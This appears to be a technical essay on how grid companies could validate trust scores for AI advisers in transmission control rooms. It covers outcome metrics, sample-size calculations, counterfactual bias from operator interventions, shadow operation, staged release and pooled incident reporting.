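A trust score needs to be tested on grids its designers did not use, because they can adjust it until it fits the grids they know. If they choose the weights so that the most successful models on five grids get the highest scores, the score will match the outcomes on those five grids even if it is useless elsewhere. A fair check would therefore mean publishing the formula, choosing an outcome and scoring the models before anyone puts them into service, and then collecting results from other grids.

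Suppose the operators of eight new grids each try a high-scoring and a low-scoring model under comparable conditions. If the score is meaningless, the high-scoring model will still do better on about four grids. It would do better on seven or more by chance only 3.5% of the time, so that result would be fairly good evidence for the score. Six wins would be much weaker evidence, because chance produces six or more 14.5% of the time.

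No published field trial appears to have compared a trust score, or even a single measure such as calibration, with later outcomes on a real grid. One reason is that there are few places to run such a trial. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described AI decision support in transmission control rooms as still in its infancy.

Companies also put only some of their models into service. Walter and colleagues describe a model that picked out outage requests that involved switching on new equipment. It had the best balance of missed cases and false alarms among the models PJM tested, but PJM kept the manual process, partly because each company's text needed different preparation. An unused model has no operational outcomes, and if only the best-scoring models go into service, their scores may be too similar to compare.

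### What counts as a better outcome

Each outcome that a company might use can make a model look better or worse than it is.

| Outcome | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Minutes of overload | Fall in a mild year, and when operators ignore bad advice and relieve the line themselves |
| Redispatch cost | Changes with fuel prices and wind. A model can also lower it by leaving less spare capacity |
| Energy not supplied | One storm can outweigh ten ordinary years |
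| Near misses | Rise when staff look harder or report more honestly |
| Harmful recommendations accepted | Someone has to judge which were harmful. Alert operators can make a poor model look good |

Redispatch cost is attractive because companies already record it and the amounts are large. *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) puts Germany's congestion costs for 2024 at about €2.77 billion, so a 1% cut would save nearly €28 million a year.

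Some companies might measure redispatch in megawatt-hours instead of by cost, but this can reverse which of two plans looks better. Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke planned switching and redispatch together on the German grid in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (2026). They found that the cheapest plan can require more redispatch than a more expensive one, because some plants cost much less to adjust than others.

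Reducing energy not supplied can also cost more than it is worth. AEMC (2026), the commission that makes the rules for Australia's main electricity market, describes the market's reliability standard for energy not supplied as a trade-off between the cost of investment and the value customers place on reliable power. A model could reduce outages slightly by having the company buy an enormous reserve. A company should therefore report costs and safety together, and count a model as better only if it improves one without making the other worse.

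The number of harmful recommendations that operators accept is probably the most useful outcome for a switching adviser, because it most directly reflects what the model and the operator do. The company should also record the harmful recommendations that operators reject. Otherwise it can't tell whether the number accepted is low because the model made few harmful recommendations or because the operators caught them.

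### How many years of experience it takes

A switching adviser that runs every five minutes makes 105,120 recommendations a year. Suppose none of them turns out to be harmful. If p is the chance that any one recommendation is harmful, the chance of such a clean year is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 105,120 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make a clean year only 5% likely:

upper limit ≈ 3 / number of recommendations = 3 / 105,120

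This is about one in 35,000, which still allows three harmful recommendations a year.

The calculation assumes that the recommendations are independent, but those at 14:00 and 14:05 concern almost the same grid state. If each day counts as a single case, the year contains only 365 cases. The limit is then three bad days a year, each with up to 288 harmful recommendations. The result also applies only to conditions like those of that year, so a year without a major storm provides very little evidence about the AI's recommendations during storms.

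To check a score, a researcher would have to compare a group of control rooms that use high-scoring models with a group that use low-scoring ones. If a and b are the average numbers of harmful events a year in the two groups, each group needs approximately:

control-room-years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

A control-room-year is one control room operating for one year. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

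| Harmful events a year in the two groups | Control-room-years needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | about 1.2 |
| 2 and 1 | about 24 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | about 235 |

In the last row, the two groups together need 470 control-room-years. With 40 control rooms, roughly one for each member of Europe's association of transmission companies, the study would take almost 12 years. Vendors would replace most of the models long before it ended.

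The formula assumes that events are independent and that every control room in a group has the same underlying rate, but neither is quite true. A storm can cause several harmful recommendations in one evening, and if these clusters double the variance of the yearly counts, the study needs twice as many control-room-years. Grids also differ, so the 1.2 in the first row is too optimistic. With only one or two control rooms in each group, the difference between the groups could easily come from the grids instead of the models.

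Researchers could progress faster by checking the link between scores and outages in steps. They could first test whether high-scoring models make fewer unsafe recommendations in live use, then whether operators accept fewer unsafe recommendations, and finally whether near misses decline as a result. Distinguishing a 2% rate of unsafe recommendations from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 independent cases per group. If each control room supplied one case a day, 13 rooms could collect enough for one group in six months.

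A good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next. If a model makes unsafe recommendations half as often but operators check it much less, they may accept more unsafe recommendations than before. Checking each step would show early on whether a score is worthless, but it can't replace the final comparison with outages.

### When a warning prevents the overload

If a model predicts an overload and the operator relieves the line, the overload never happens, and the useful warning looks like a false alarm in the records. For this reason, Kok and colleagues compare a forecast with the measured load only when the operator took no action.

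Leaving out the other cases creates its own bias. Suppose a model gives 50 overload warnings in a year, and 40 of those overloads would have happened without intervention. The operators act on 45 of the warnings, including 38 of the 40 correct ones.

| Way of counting | Correct warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads in the records, all warnings | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| Only warnings the operators ignored | 2 of 5 | 40% |
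| What would have happened without intervention | 40 of 50 | 80% |

The ignored warnings make the model look half as accurate as it is, because the operators mostly ignored the ones they had good reason to doubt.

Retraining a model on these records can teach it not to predict overloads, and Kok and colleagues warn that the company may not find out until real overloads damage its equipment. The company therefore has to estimate what the load would have been without the intervention. After a switching action, it can do this fairly well by restoring the old layout in a simulator and recalculating the flows. The estimate is much harder to make when the warning changes what other people do.

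Australia has many warnings of that kind. AEMO, which operates the main electricity market there, declares a "lack of reserve" when spare capacity runs low. WattClarity's *Actual lack of reserve level 2 on Friday 19th December 2025* (2025) reproduces a notice for New South Wales, which had 664 megawatts in reserve and needed 700. AEMO wrote that it was "seeking an immediate market response". If generators respond to such a notice and nobody loses power, an analyst can't tell from the outcome alone whether the notice was necessary.

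A learned model estimates how wrong the forecasts might be, which helps set the level at which AEMO issues these warnings. According to AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), Shell Energy and two industry associations asked AEMO to lower the model's confidence level from 95% to 50%. They argued that the higher confidence level causes false warnings, which could lead AEMO to activate emergency reserve contracts. AEMO kept 95% for now and left the question to a later consultation.

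AEMO declares a shortage when the probability of involuntary load shedding is "more than remote", under the rule in AEMC's *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions*, so most correct warnings should end without load shedding. Counting the warnings that had no power cut after them therefore would not settle this dispute. To judge the confidence level, AEMO would also have to estimate what generators would have done without the warning.

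### Replaying past days

Replaying past days is the cheapest way to compare a model with what happened on the grid. A grid company selects the days, gives the model only the data available at the time, and simulates the actions it recommends. The company then compares the results with those of the operators' actions. The model must not have trained on those days. The sample should also include days that looked dangerous but ended well, because a set of known disasters would favour a model that always recommends drastic action.

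Even a large replay may not allow the most important comparison, which is with what the operators did. Donkiewicz and colleagues used a conventional optimisation program to replay 71 days on the German grid, hour by hour. Switching up to five lines reduced the simulated redispatch volume by about 7% compared with no switching optimisation. They could not fairly compare the program's plans with the operators' actions, so the 7% is not evidence of a reduction relative to current practice. The operators may have received better forecasts later in the day, and they had to follow rules that the program left out.

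TenneT's evidence for its switching tool has a similar gap. The 2024 paper on the *GridOptions Tool* reports that simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%, but this figure comes from calculations using day-ahead forecasts. The paper lists a later check against real-time grid data as future work.

Operators can judge whether a replayed recommendation would have been practical. Donkiewicz and colleagues showed seven solutions to operating staff from the four German transmission companies. The staff found all seven plausible at first sight, but said some might not be worth the effort, for example because the staff would have to coordinate with power plant staff. With only seven solutions, up to 35% of all the program's solutions could still be implausible, even if the researchers had picked the seven at random.

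Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) used such judgements more systematically in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. They showed operators possible grid layouts, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into rules for the software. A company could ask the same question about a model's recommendations and record the share that operators would carry out, though this measures how practical the advice is more than how safe it is.

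Replay also lets two models face the same conditions, which removes much of the effect of chance. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) ran a controller through 764 simulated week-long scenarios, with and without a component for dealing with line outages. The controller completed 706 scenarios with the component and 700 without it. The results differed in only 16 scenarios, of which the controller completed 11 only with the component and five only without it. Sixteen flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 21% of the time, so the component may not help.

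The paper acknowledges that the controller was developed and tested on the same challenge. A score needs evidence from grids its designers did not use, and the models in such a comparison should also be tested on grids their developers did not use.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the company records the model's output before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight can't influence the result. This works best when the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For example, the amount of reserve a company needed yesterday is almost the same however it chose the reserve.

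Great Britain's system operator planned a trial of this kind. It used to recalculate its reserve levels only twice a year, when the clocks changed. *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (National Grid ESO, now NESO, 2023) describes a learned model that sets reserve levels from current data and forecasts. On average, the model recommended 380 megawatts less reserve for covering shortages than the existing method, and performed equally well for surpluses. The next step was to run the model in shadow mode so that staff could explore and comment on its recommendations.

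A smaller reserve is an improvement only if it is still large enough. If the company accepts a shortage of reserve in 1% of half-hours, it should expect about 175 shortages a year. A model that would have caused 300 may be saving money by taking more risk. National Grid ESO reports that the model followed the accepted level of risk more closely than the old method did, but does not give the number of shortages under each. A year of shadow operation could supply both numbers.

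Savings after the model goes live are harder to attribute. NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that the first phase of a programme to improve balancing lowered costs by £368 million. That figure covers balancing as well as reserve setting, so it does not show how much any single model saved.

A switching adviser is harder to test in shadow operation, because the grid responds to the operator's action and the company can only simulate what the adviser's would have done. Operators also don't depend on the advice during the trial, so it can't show whether they would catch the adviser's mistakes. Getting their opinions also takes planning. National Grid ESO found that shift staff were often too busy for meetings, so it relied on a control engineer who had moved to an office team but still worked one shift a week.

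### Staged release

After shadow operation, a company can give a model more influence in stages and set conditions for each. Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) propose such a process in a paper for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. Developers specify the requirements, build and test the system offline, then run it online under supervision. The project must meet criteria at the end of each stage before it can continue. The paper's example is an AI system that chooses the settings for protection equipment.

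*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for medicine, in which a system starts by monitoring patients and raising alerts, then makes recommendations that a person reviews, and only later acts within narrow limits. Each step requires more evidence of safe and stable behaviour. A switching adviser could likewise start in shadow operation, then advise operators in one region, and later cover the whole grid.

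The criteria are hard to set because harmful recommendations are rare. Suppose a company won't let an adviser leave shadow operation until there is evidence that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 is harmful. By the rule used earlier, this takes about 3,000 independent cases with no harmful recommendations, or more than eight years at one case a day. The company would have to rely on hidden benchmark cases for rare situations and use the live trial mainly to check ordinary ones. It should also state in advance which events would return the model to the previous stage, such as one accepted recommendation that broke the N-1 rule.

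A staged release can help check a trust score if several regions or companies take part and receive the model in random order. Those still waiting serve as a comparison group. Without random order, a cautious company would probably start with its quietest region, where almost any model would look safe.

### Alternating weeks with and without the model

A single company can compare a model with ordinary practice by dividing the year into pairs of neighbouring weeks and using the model in one week of each pair, chosen at random. Pairing the weeks keeps the seasons balanced, and choosing at random prevents managers from turning the model off whenever a difficult week is coming.

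The trial may still have to be very long. Suppose redispatch costs €2 million in an average week, with a standard deviation of €1 million, and the model saves 10%, or €200,000. For the same 80% power, the company needs:

weeks with the model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (weekly variation / weekly saving)² = 2 × 7.84 × 5² = 392

It also needs 392 weeks without the model, for a total of 15 years. If wind, demand and fuel prices can predict most of the weekly changes and reduce the unexplained variation to €500,000, the total falls to less than four years. Alternating by day would give more periods, but an outage or a change to a power plant's schedule can affect the following day.

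Operators may also learn a good switching action from the adviser one week and use it again in a week without the adviser. That would shrink the difference in costs and make the adviser look less useful than it is.

This trial shows whether a model helps, but to check a trust score, the company would have to alternate between a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring model. Both would first have to pass the minimum safety tests, because no company should put a model it considers unsafe into service for an experiment. Their scores might then be too close for the comparison to reveal much.

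### Pooling incident reports

No single control room has enough harmful events to check a trust score, so companies would have to combine their records. Each record would need the exact model version, its trust score at the time, the state of the grid, the recommendation and what the operator did. It should also include a simulation of the opposite decision, so that an analyst can see whether accepting or rejecting the advice made things worse.

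The companies also need to report how many recommendations their models make. Ten harmful recommendations out of a million is a rate of one in 100,000. A company that reports only two harmful recommendations has a rate four times as high if its model made just 50,000 in total.

Regular public reporting is possible. AEMO's *NEM Lack of Reserve Framework Quarterly Reports* go back to April 2018 and continued with the July 2026 report. AEMC's *Forecast notices set by the deterministic method vs the forecast uncertainty measure* uses these reports to show which warnings got their level from the learned model and which from a fixed rule.

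The Australian series also shows why reports need version numbers. Akman's *Embracing uncertainty in operational forecasting* describes a model that entered service in 2017, was trained on more than a billion forecasts and was due for retraining every quarter. In 2024, AEMO decided to replace it with a different kind of model, built in-house. An analyst who treated all the warnings since 2018 as one model's output would be averaging over dozens of versions.

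Companies may hesitate to report near misses if a regulator could use the reports against them, especially in the United States, where violations of reliability standards carry heavy fines. American aviation reduced this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers. Grid companies could send their reports to a research institute, which would publish the totals without naming companies.

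Even complete reports could mislead if well-staffed companies tend to buy the highest-scoring models, because their control rooms might have fewer incidents with any model. Comparing each company with itself, before and after it changes models, removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. If the rate of harmful recommendations fell at 15 of 20 companies after they installed higher-scoring models, a result at least that good would occur by chance alone only 2% of the time. Analysts would still have to check whether those companies had retrained their operators or built new lines in the same period.
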